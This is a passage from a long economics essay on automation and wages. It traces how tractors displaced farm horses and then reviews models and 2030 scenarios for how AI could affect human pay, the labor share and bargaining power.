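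To explain who bought tractors and when, Olmstead and Rhode collected data on 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959, including cropland per farm, farm wages, and the costs of land, tractors and gasoline. Earlier studies had asked how large a farm must be for a tractor to pay, and took its size as given. But many farmers bought or rented more land once they had a tractor. In one survey of North and South Dakota, 44 percent of tractor buyers did so, adding 139 acres on average. Olmstead and Rhode therefore estimated two equations together:

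log of cropland per farm = a × (log odds of owning a tractor) + other factors

log odds of owning a tractor = b × (log of cropland per farm) + other factors

The odds are the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without one. To separate cause from effect, the analysis used variables that should directly affect either farm size or tractor ownership, but not both. For example, the date when settlers arrived in a state affects farm size, and the price of gasoline affects tractor ownership.

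Olmstead and Rhode found b to be about 0.80, so 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent. The reverse effect, a, was about 0.24. Larger farms accounted for only about 8 percent of the rise in tractor ownership between 1920 and 1960, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounted for another 22 percent. Year effects, which absorb any nationwide change, accounted for most of the rest. Olmstead and Rhode think these mainly reflect better machines. The regression can't separate better machines from other nationwide changes, but the history of tractor design fits their interpretation.

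### Why cheaper horses and feed slowed the change

Studies from the period usually found that horses and tractors cost about the same to use, even though tractors were about to replace horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was because the price of horses responded to the tractor. A horse lives for many years and has few uses besides work, so when demand drops, its price falls until someone will buy it. Tractor prices fell steeply in the 1910s and early 1920s, and horse prices fell nearly as fast. After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Feed got cheaper too, because tractors needed none and helped farmers grow more. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

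Falling prices kept horses competitive for a while, especially in places tractors had barely reached. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, yet horse prices there had halved in five years as northern farms and cities got rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California even took horses in trade and shipped them to the southern market.

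Low prices keep existing horses at work but discourage breeders from raising more. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and $150 to raise to working age, and then works for ten years. If its work is worth $120 a year, it earns $200 more than its keep over its life (ignoring interest), and breeders make money. If tractors cut the value of its work to $110 a year, the surplus is only $100, and nobody will spend $150 to raise a replacement. The farmer still gains $10 a year by working the horse, and would give it up only if its work were worth less than $100 a year.

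Olmstead and Rhode tested this with the ratio between the price of a mature horse and the cost of raising one. It resembles Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market value to the cost of replacing it. In the example, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 0.67. They estimated rearing costs from a 1912 government survey and updated them with the prices of feed, land, labor and credit. They compared yearly changes in the ratio with yearly changes in the proportion of colts among draft animals from 1914 to 1960. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the proportion of colts by roughly 7 to 9 percent.

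Breeders reacted quickly. By the mid-1920s, the number of licensed stallions and jacks in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Animals still supplied 60 percent of farm pulling power in 1930, but for most of the period after the mid-1920s they made up less than a third of new capacity. The change was visible in breeding about a decade before it was visible in the number of animals at work.

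Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, doubt that horse prices did much to slow the adoption of tractors. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land each year. Given actual prices and wages, the model reproduces the slow spread of tractors without any hesitation or obstacles on the farmers' part. Holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But that experiment lets feed and other operating costs change, so it tests only part of Olmstead and Rhode's account. It is also little help in understanding breeding, where the purchase price matters most. The model is a better guide to tractors than to horses, since it predicts a much steeper fall in horse numbers after 1940 than actually occurred.

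### Comparative advantage when a worker costs money to keep

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't keep horses employed. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of hauling (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. In the time it takes to plow an acre, the horse could do 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor could do 10.

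A farmer has 3 acres to plow each day and can use any spare capacity to haul goods for pay. A tractor working alone plows for 0.6 of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If a horse plows one of the acres, the tractor needs only 0.4 of the day for the other two and hauls 30 ton-miles. The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it would add by hauling. This is the gain expected from the textbook argument, and the horse always has something useful to do.

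Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on what the 10 ton-miles are worth. The essay doesn't give prices, but suppose the horse costs $1 a day to keep.

| What the tractor can do in a day | Price of a ton-mile | What the horse adds | Value of that | Does the farmer keep the horse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 15 cents | 10 ton-miles | $1.50 | Yes |
| 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 8 cents | 10 ton-miles | $0.80 | No |
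| 10 acres or 50 ton-miles | 15 cents | 5 ton-miles | $0.75 | No |

In the second row, trucks and tractors have multiplied and made hauling cheap. The horse plows as well as before and still has its comparative advantage, but its work is no longer worth the cost of keeping it. In the third row, hauling is still expensive, but tractors have become twice as fast at plowing, the job the horse did best. The horse's contribution is the tractor time it saves multiplied by the value of that time, which is how Restrepo calculates wages under full substitution. The result does not depend on the cost of feeding the horse.

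### The cost that horses could not cover

Cheaper feed should have helped the horse. Even with hauling at 8 cents, the farmer would keep it if its upkeep also fell to 80 cents. Readers of the essay asked in the comments why the horse's earnings fell faster than its costs if tractors made feed cheaper as well as transport.

Feed was only one of several costs of keeping a horse. Suppose a horse does $100 of work a year and costs $100 a year to keep, of which $50 is feed, $30 is the farmer's time, and $20 is stabling and veterinary care. If the price of feed halves, the total falls to $75, so the horse is still worth keeping if the value of its work drops by 25 percent, but not if it drops by 50 percent. If the value of the farmer's time then doubles, the total rises to $105, which more than cancels the saving on feed.

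The evidence suggests that people's time was a large and growing cost of using draft animals. According to government estimates that Olmstead and Rhode use, American farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, about 760 million fewer than around 1920. That implies about 1.55 billion hours around 1920, or nearly 60 hours a year per animal. By 1944 farmers were also saving about 1.1 billion hours a year on growing feed and 940 million in the fields. Much of the cost of feed was therefore human labor too.

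Real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, farms in the late 1950s would have had about 30 percent fewer tractors. A horse team took more of a worker's time per acre than a tractor did, so each rise in wages increased the cost of farming with horses more. This looks like the Baumol effect, in which rising wages make work more expensive if it still takes as much labor as before, as with cutting hair or grooming a horse.

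Wages can't explain the earlier losses, though. They were stagnant until about 1930 and then halved by 1934, yet the pulling power that animals supplied fell by 35 percent between 1920 and 1940, more likely because tractors and trucks improved. Animal power fell by 78 percent between 1940 and 1960, when machines were still improving and wages were also rising.

A study of cotton farms around Belton, South Carolina, in 1918 found that 38 cents of every dollar spent growing crops went to human labor, 21 cents to mule labor, and about 16 cents each to rent and fertilizer. George Ellenberg describes the study in a chapter of *Mule South to Tractor South*, which Miller reprints in full in *Book Review*. A machine that saved only the mule's cost would have had limited appeal, but one that also saved some of the plowman's time could save much more. Farmers also liked tractors because they avoided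 the nuisance of looking after horses all year, according to Mordecai Ezekiel, an economist at the Department of Agriculture.

Horses also ate when they weren't working. White reports that plowing took about 60 percent of the power needed in a year to grow wheat, so farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the plowing season. Even an early tractor that could only plow removed the reason to feed those extra horses all year.

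Feed prices did matter when horses and tractors cost about the same to run. The chapter that Miller reprints mentions a survey of 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, which found that tractors were cheaper to run in 1920, when feed was expensive, and horses were cheaper the next year. But the price of feed could fall only so far, because the land had other uses. Around 1915, farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 79 million acres of cropland and grazed another 80 million acres of pasture. As their numbers fell, farmers used the cropland to grow crops for sale and most of the pasture for dairy cows and beef cattle.

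Tractors ran on gasoline and didn't need pasture, so the horse's main necessity got cheaper, whereas workers in the fixed-factor model face more expensive food and housing as their pay falls. Most horses still lost their work, so wages could fall below the cost of living even if machines made necessities cheaper.

In towns, horses probably became less productive too. One commenter on the essay pointed out that cities rebuilt their roads for cars and that supermarkets have nowhere to tie up a horse. The commenter suggested that a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues might become less productive once 99 percent of those colleagues were AI systems.

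Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse, much as human-only work requires a person. The United States still had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, about a fifth of the old peak. More of them were on farms than in 1960, and owners kept nearly all of the 5.3 million for recreation.

### Leontief's analogy and its critics

Tractors replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers or a quarter of farm employment at the time. Many of the people who left farms found jobs in factories, offices and shops, and pay kept rising. Unlike these workers, horses had almost no outside option, because trucks had already taken over hauling.

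The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief thought people might eventually lose their jobs as horses had. He argued that machines could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that people would become less important to production, just as horses had (reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus, 2015). In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used horses to criticize the standard measure of productivity. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, output per horse rises every year, and the last horse on the farm looks like the most productive one in history. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers want more workers. He also expected deep wage cuts to delay labor-saving machines only temporarily, because the machines would keep improving.

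Leontief's worry about unemployment looked justified in 1982, when the American rate passed 10 percent. But the rate fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times in the following decades, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out, and technology's effects showed up more as wage inequality and disruption for particular workers. This counts against Leontief's timing more than against the analogy with horses, since forecasts of the horse's decline had also failed for 150 years before one came true.

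One objection economists have raised to the analogy is based on comparative advantage. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They concluded that most workers would still have useful tasks, though some might need income support. DeLong replied in *What would “peak human” look like?* by rewriting their argument with horses in place of workers, to show that someone could have said the same a century ago. The plowing example supports DeLong, because the horse kept its comparative advantage but its work was worth less than its upkeep.

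DeLong argues that people did better than horses because every earlier machine needed a human brain to control it. Each new source of power therefore created work for people even as it replaced their muscles. This protects people only as long as machines can't control themselves.

In *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, Horton argues that horses were replaced because they were extremely specialized. They could only push or pull, whereas most low-paid jobs mix physical, mental and emotional skills. A delivery driver who loses a job at about $16 an hour can find many others at similar pay with little training, from customer service to building maintenance. An accountant at $36 an hour has far fewer alternatives, so Horton thinks accountants are more like horses than drivers are. This is a good argument about which workers would suffer most under partial automation. It doesn't hold under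 full substitution, because machines could also do the driver's other possible jobs.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, roughly 100 times better at everything, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. He concludes that people would specialize and become more productive as AI spread. The farm record doesn't fit this explanation well. Tractors were excellent at plowing years before they could cultivate corn, and horses and tractors divided the work on the same farms for decades. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticity of substitution between horse and tractor services at about 5.5, which is high but far from the infinite elasticity of perfect substitutes. Imperfect substitution delayed the replacement of horses but didn't prevent it.

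His point about tools is stronger. Horses, he writes, can't use technology or capital, while people become more productive with better equipment. That is too sweeping for horses, since canals multiplied what one could pull and teams once drew combine harvesters across western wheat fields. But no horse could move from pulling a plow to driving a tractor, and a farmworker could. Under full substitution, the question becomes whether investors would still equip people when they could buy machines that work alone. The essay on horse employment addresses this in its comments with a model much like Trammell's example of capital that can work with or without people, except that the technology people use can improve too:

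output = A_h · L^α · K_h^(1−α) + A_r · K_r

The wage is proportional to A_h · (A_h/A_r)^((1−α)/α), where A_h measures how good the technology that people work with is and A_r measures how good robot technology is. The wage stays constant only if A_h grows at 1 − α times the rate of A_r. With the usual value of one third for 1 − α, if robots improve by 10 percent a year, the technology that people work with must improve by about 3.3 percent a year. If it improves by only 1.5 percent, wages fall by about 2.75 percent a year and halve in roughly 25 years. So people's ability to use tools could protect wages indefinitely, but only if the tools improve fast enough compared with the robots.

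Tabarrok also expects people to spend the gains from AI on things that other people make, which is close to Albrecht's argument. By contrast, people spent most of the income from mechanized farming on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. If machines can do every job, this objection holds only to the extent that buyers want a person to do the work. The recreational horses of 1999 suggest that such demand can exist and still support far fewer workers than before. Tabarrok names two developments that would defeat his case. One is fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence that replace many workers while adding little to growth. The other is a product that only AI can make and that everyone spends much of their income on, such as status goods in virtual reality.

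Horses also differed from people in that breeders controlled their numbers. Breeders raised fewer horses when it stopped being profitable, which kept the remaining animals scarcer than they would otherwise have been. Parents don't raise children in order to rent out their labor, so a fall in demand for human work need not shrink the population in the same way. Without that decline, workers would not become scarcer in a way that supports wages, so the loss would show up mainly in pay rather than in numbers.

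Even if machines could do every job, people would still differ from horses in being able to own property and vote, since neither depends on being useful at work. A farmer who replaced a team with a tractor kept the land that had fed the horses and could sell what it grew, while the horses had no claim on any of it. People who own some of the machines or land would be in the farmer's position. Those who own nothing would be closer to the horses' position, except that, as Leontief put it, "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. He wanted voters to shorten the working week and support family incomes through taxes and benefits, without holding back automation.

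## How wages move while some work is still done only by people

People may go through a period when machines do most kinds of work but a few kinds still need a person. Pay could rise steeply in that period, or it could collapse well before the last human job disappears. Much depends on how many machines there are and how many people move into the remaining work. Horses went through a similar period, losing much of their value while farms still needed them for jobs that tractors could not do.

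### Why pay can peak just before the last tasks go

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks. Machines can do a fraction Φ of them, and at any of those tasks one machine does as much as one worker. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, since no amount of extra bookkeeping makes up for a missing repair. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, K machines and L workers produce

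Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

and the wage is

w = (Y/L)² · (1 − Φ)² / A

where A is the general level of productivity. These formulas apply as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). With fewer machines than that, a worker earns the same as a machine, which is A. The table gives the wage as a multiple of what workers would earn with no machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage, 10 machines per worker | Labor share | Wage, 100 machines per worker | Labor share |
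|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 | 99% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 10.0 | 95% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 18.6 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 30.5 | 55% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 9% | 18.8 | 22% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 | 1% |

Automation raises pay by increasing output, which makes the tasks that still need a person more valuable. It also lowers pay, because people whose tasks machines have taken over crowd into the remaining ones, and the crowding gets worse as fewer tasks remain. With 10 machines per worker, pay peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks and falls back to its starting level by 91 percent. With 100 machines per worker, pay peaks at about 90 percent, and the peak is more than six times as high as with 10.

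The more machines there are, the later and higher the wage peaks. With unlimited machines, the wage is A/(1 − Φ)², where A is the wage without machines and Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. That is 100 times A when 10 percent of tasks still require people and 10,000 times A when 1 percent do. When machines become able to do the last task, the wage immediately drops back to A.

The Baumol effect is at its strongest here, just before it ends. If a barber could learn some of the last tasks, barbershops would have to match the very high pay for those tasks, and haircuts would become very expensive. As soon as no employer needed a person, the barber's outside option would shrink to the earnings of a machine. Restrepo's floor under total wages holds in this example, since pay ends up exactly where it would be with no machines, but someone who had been earning 30 times as much still loses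 all of that gain.

### The race between automation and new machines

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that technical progress moves the limit of what machines can do up this ranking at a steady rate. The human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a limit to how much compute any human task needs. If so, machines can do every task by some date, and wages eventually collapse however much people save and invest. New occupations don't prevent this, because in their view a new job only recombines tiny tasks that people already did. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, reading the output and judging whether to try again.

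If the ranking has no top, or if society reserves some work for human judges and priests, people always keep some tasks. Their pay then depends on a race. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction a of the remaining tasks each year. In the long run, owners add machines at the rate

g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With Korinek and Suh's values, g is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, or 18 percent a year. Wages in the long run then behave as follows.

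| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Growth of wages each year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the no-machine level and stay there |

When the pace of automation, a, is at most 9 percent, wages grow at a/(1 − σ), where the elasticity σ is 0.5, so faster automation raises pay faster. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at (g − a)/σ. Owners can't build machines fast enough to make full use of the newly automated tasks, so faster automation slows the growth of pay. Wages grow more slowly than output in this range, so the labor share shrinks toward zero while pay keeps rising. Above 18 percent, people are no longer scarcer than machines.

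The growth rates are high because Korinek and Suh assume that a machine produces half its own value every year, so these rates don't indicate how fast actual wages would grow. More importantly, the pace of automation that raises wages fastest is only half the pace that makes them collapse. A government that tried to raise wages faster by speeding up automation would therefore need to know quite precisely where the economy stood.

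Korinek and Suh also simulate four cases year by year. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow at close to the same rate, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years end. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. Wages fall by almost two thirds, from the roughly 1.4 implied by the starting values to 0.5 after the collapse.

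In the remaining case, machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks, but people still do a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse much as in the five-year case, then start to recover around year 9, when owners have built enough machines to make people scarce again. A collapse in pay would therefore not prove that machines could do every job, and it might not be permanent.

These simulations treat workers as interchangeable, which matters a great deal for the last tasks still done only by people. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most workers' labor. They also find that a government could raise wages by slowing automation or reserving enough jobs for people, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

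### When compute is short and when capabilities are short

People may still do a job because machines can't, or because the machines' owners have more profitable uses for the compute. Restrepo shows that wages move differently in each case. In the earlier example, a $36 maintenance contract needs an hour of repairs and an hour of bookkeeping, and 100 workers can do either. A machine would use 10 units of compute for the repairs and 2 for the bookkeeping.

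The contract simplifies Restrepo's model, in which firms can vary the mix of work. Suppose first that machines can do both jobs but compute is scarce. Owners put their compute into bookkeeping, where 2 units save an hour of work. Bookkeepers gradually move into repairs, and the wage stays at $18 until compute reaches 200 units and all 100 people do repairs. After that, owners use compute for repairs too, and the wage is $30. It never reaches $36, because machines can already do repairs and owners use them as soon as the wage is high enough to make it worthwhile.

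The jump from $18 to $30 occurs only because each contract needs the two jobs in fixed proportions. When firms can vary the proportions, pay moves smoothly. A worker's wage dips while machines are taking over one of the easier tasks, rises again between these takeovers, and eventually follows the value of the compute the worker saves. Total wages rise throughout.

Wages rise and fall in jumps if compute is plentiful and new capabilities are the limit, because firms then adopt each capability as soon as it works. With 1,000 units of compute, the wage doubles from $18 to $36 when machines become able to keep books, and drops to $30 when they become able to do repairs. Automating one of a skill's earlier tasks can raise or lower pay, and pay may fall if the productivity gain is small. But Restrepo proves that automating the last task always cuts pay at once. Until then, workers with that skill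 earn a premium because only they can do work that the economy needs, and afterward they have no other task to move to.

How far the wage drops depends on how much compute the last task takes. If machines could do repairs with 2 units instead of 10, the wage would fall from $36 to $18.

Restrepo thinks the actual path could combine both patterns. In the jagged pattern, high pay is a poor guide to which occupations are safe, because a large wage premium gives developers a strong reason to automate the work. In his view, a central policy question is how to help workers share this risk.

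### Automation that learns from people's work

Both models take the arrival of new capabilities as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, instead make it depend on the work that the economy does. Each task leaves data behind, and a machine's productivity at task i is

f_i · D_i^η

where D_i is the data that has accumulated on the task, f_i measures how useful that data is to machines, and η is a number between 0 and 1, so that each further bit of data helps less. People who do a job therefore help to train the machines that will replace them.

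Farboodi and colleagues find that wages rise at first and then stay flat if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1/η, but grow without limit if it is above 1/η. If η is 0.5, for example, wages keep growing only if the elasticity is above 2, meaning that tasks can replace one another quite easily. Because 1/η is always above 1, wages eventually stay flat at Korinek and Suh's elasticity of 0.5.

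Poor substitution between tasks made the last human tasks valuable in the table above, but here it hurts workers. The economy has to keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, which generates the data they lack. Machines eventually take over almost everything, and the loss of work cancels the gain from higher productivity. When tasks substitute easily, buyers turn to whatever machines already do cheaply, so data on the other tasks accumulates slowly and people keep some of them.

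That protection fails if data on one task also helps machines with similar tasks and chains of such links connect the whole economy. Machines then do every task in the long run, whatever the two numbers are. This could still take a long time. With a fixed stock of capital, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time, so a fraction that halved between year 10 and year 20 might not halve again until year 40. If owners can also accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive but long-run wages stay flat.

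The result assumes that human work leaves usable data, which is much truer of some jobs than others. A driver in a car full of sensors leaves a great deal of data, while a barber in a shop without cameras leaves almost none. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies currently hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce data on tasks that machines can't yet do, but they expect this problem to be temporary. If Wong is right that no record contains what a teacher senses in a classroom, it could last. The model also holds people's own productivity constant, so it excludes any rise in pay from better tools.

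### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use similar ideas to build numerical scenarios for the next few years in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as electricians and cooks, do hands-on work that AI doesn't affect, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Baumol's favorite examples are split between the groups, with barbers in the hands-on group and teachers and musicians in the cognitive one.

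| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
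| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Hands-on pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work. GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, but the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group therefore receive about 60 percent of what GDP would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32), almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

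The total doesn't change, but a large amount of pay shifts from cognitive workers to hands-on workers. Pay for hands-on jobs rises by a third because a bigger economy needs more of that work and AI can't do it. The total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31 percent. The share of the labor force in cognitive jobs falls by about 13 percentage points. The share in hands-on jobs rises by roughly 5 points, and unemployment rises by the other 8.

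Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how quickly their wages adjust. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below the no-AI path and hands-on pay rises 70 percent above it, but cognitive unemployment stays under 3 percent. If cognitive wages adjust very slowly, cognitive pay ends up 3 percent above the no-AI path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in the two groups can differ so much because few people can switch between them quickly. Baumol's argument that pay in one kind of work can't lag behind pay in another for long depends on workers being able to move, and in the model the two groups' wages do become equal again in the long run.

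The other important assumption concerns how readily investors supply capital. To a first approximation,

change in the average wage = productivity gain − (2/3) × rise in the rental price of capital

where 2/3 is capital's share of income divided by labor's. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's tasks and saves 0.45 (in logarithms) on each, which would raise wages by about 5.5 percent if capital cost the same as before. But demand for capital pushes its rental price up by 4.6 percent, and wages rise by only about 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 30 percent above its no-AI path if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, and 9 percent below it if they respond weakly. This is the race between automation and new machines again, over a period of four years.

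Workers can do worse under less capable AI than under the most capable AI. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's modest savings with the extreme scenario's displacement of workers and a weak supply of capital. In that case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

Compensating them in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues call a transfer of that size unprecedented as a response to technological change. Helland's co-author Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this too pessimistic. Young people can train as nurses while accountants retire, so some of the adjustment can happen without anyone losing a job. Governments could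 also move taxes from work to consumption. He calculates that, at a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar moved would reduce workers' tax burden by 55 cents. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one would require a net transfer to workers as a group.

Alex Tabarrok's precedents for large payments are less persuasive. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain made a one-time payment to slaveowners of about 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Both are well short of the 9 percent that cognitive workers would need every year for as long as their losses lasted. Tabarrok also concedes that retirement and new entrants would make little difference by 2030.

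### Why a falling labor share can raise pay

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7 percent while the labor share falls by a quarter. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that this combination is normal.

In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages provably depends only on capital per worker. In the table of tasks and machines, wages peak at a labor share of about 65 percent with 10 machines per worker and about 55 percent with 100. Further automation lowers labor's share, which raises wages while the share is above the wage-maximizing level and lowers them once it is below.

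Autor and Kausik then estimate which side of the peak real economies are on, and find that the labor share is too high to maximize wages in all twelve industrial countries they study. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the share would raise the average US wage by about 2.4 percent, and they attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the share's decline. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

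These estimates are much weaker than the theorem. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the gain from a lower labor share depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars for the United States. If they had measured capital in thousands of dollars, that logarithm would be negative and the estimated effect would probably change sign, even though the choice of units shouldn't affect whether automation raises pay. The estimates also assume competition, and they note that a fall in the labor share caused by firms gaining market power would lower wages directly.

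### Pay and jobs so far

The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027, so current data cannot yet distinguish them. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labor market as "relatively muted" in economy-wide figures up to September 2026, and the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations as mixed. In late 2025, the 18 percent of American firms that used AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. AI exposure, by a measure based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, averaged 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in hands-on ones.

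Even before AI, pay in cognitive jobs and pay in hands-on jobs were only loosely linked. Among unemployed people who found work in 2010–2019, 19 percent of those from cognitive jobs moved to hands-on ones, and 11 percent of those from hands-on jobs moved to cognitive ones. Of former sales and office workers, 28 percent moved to hands-on work, compared with 10 percent of former managers and professionals. Layoffs among receptionists are therefore likely to affect a barber's pay sooner than layoffs among lawyers.

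By 2030, hands-on pay would pull ahead of cognitive pay by less than 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 6 percent in the substantial one and about 50 percent in the extreme one. The modest gap would be hard to notice in wage data. Barbers' pay rose only about 6 percent after inflation in the 20 years to May 2025, with no such surge. Service pay probably still follows pay in the other jobs that service workers could get, but the recent evidence for this is only that no break is visible. Nordhaus's industry-by-industry test measured the link directly, but its data ended in 2001.

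## Whether people keep bargaining power without a better job to go to

A barber can still bargain without the competition among employers that drives the Baumol effect. The barber's pay then depends on what the shop could do instead of employing the barber, such as renting a machine.

### How a cheaper machine shrinks the bargain

The standard formula for bargained pay, which economists take from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, is

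wage = s × (value of the work to the employer) + (1 − s) × (worker's outside option)

Here s is the worker's bargaining share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a barber brings in $50 an hour and has an outside option worth $15. If s is 0.5, the barber earns $32.50.

Now suppose the shop can rent a machine that does the same hour of work for c. It won't pay the barber more than c, however much the haircuts bring in, so the two sides divide only the gap between the outside option and c:

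wage = s × c + (1 − s) × (worker's outside option)

This holds while c is below the value of the work and no lower than the outside option.

| Hourly cost of the machine (c) | Wage if s = 0.2 | Wage if s = 0.5 | Wage if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $22.00 | $32.50 | $43.00 |
| $40 | $20.00 | $27.50 | $35.00 |
| $20 | $16.00 | $17.50 | $19.00 |
| $15 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |

The barber keeps the job in every row, and the shop never rents the machine. At $15, the barber's bargaining skill makes no difference. Below $15, the barber is better off leaving and the shop is better off renting the machine.

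Some evidence suggests that the threat of automation alone lowers pay. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019) combined American survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job. Workers in jobs that machines could take over earned less even where employers had not adopted the technology, and the effect was larger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts a larger effect for workers with more bargaining power, because a $1 fall in the machine's cost, c, lowers the wage by the worker's share, s, of that dollar. When the machine's cost drops from $40 to $20 an hour, a worker with a share of 0.8 loses $16 an hour and one with a share of 0.2 loses $4. But pay in easily automated jobs may also have lagged for other reasons, such as foreign competition, and this kind of index can't fully separate those effects from the threat of automation.

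*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) finds that exposure to industrial robots in Germany increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of the east where unions were weaker. This need not contradict Arnoud, who studied pay itself, because Byambasuren studied the gap between the value workers add and what they earn. A strong union could keep that gap small and still have more pay to lose.

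The threat of automation may also hold wages down in good times. In Leduc and Liu's model in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), this threat grows during expansions, when workers are scarce and would otherwise win raises. In an early version, *Robots or Workers?*, they argued that this helps explain why American wages grew slowly after the Great Recession despite very low unemployment.

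The barber's $15 isn't fixed either. If it is the pay at another shop, that shop can rent the same machine, so its best offer also falls as machines get cheaper. Once no employer would pay more than the machine costs, the outside option falls toward the value of nonemployment. So it matters whether wages respond to what people have to live on without a job, or only to other job offers.

### Other jobs raise pay

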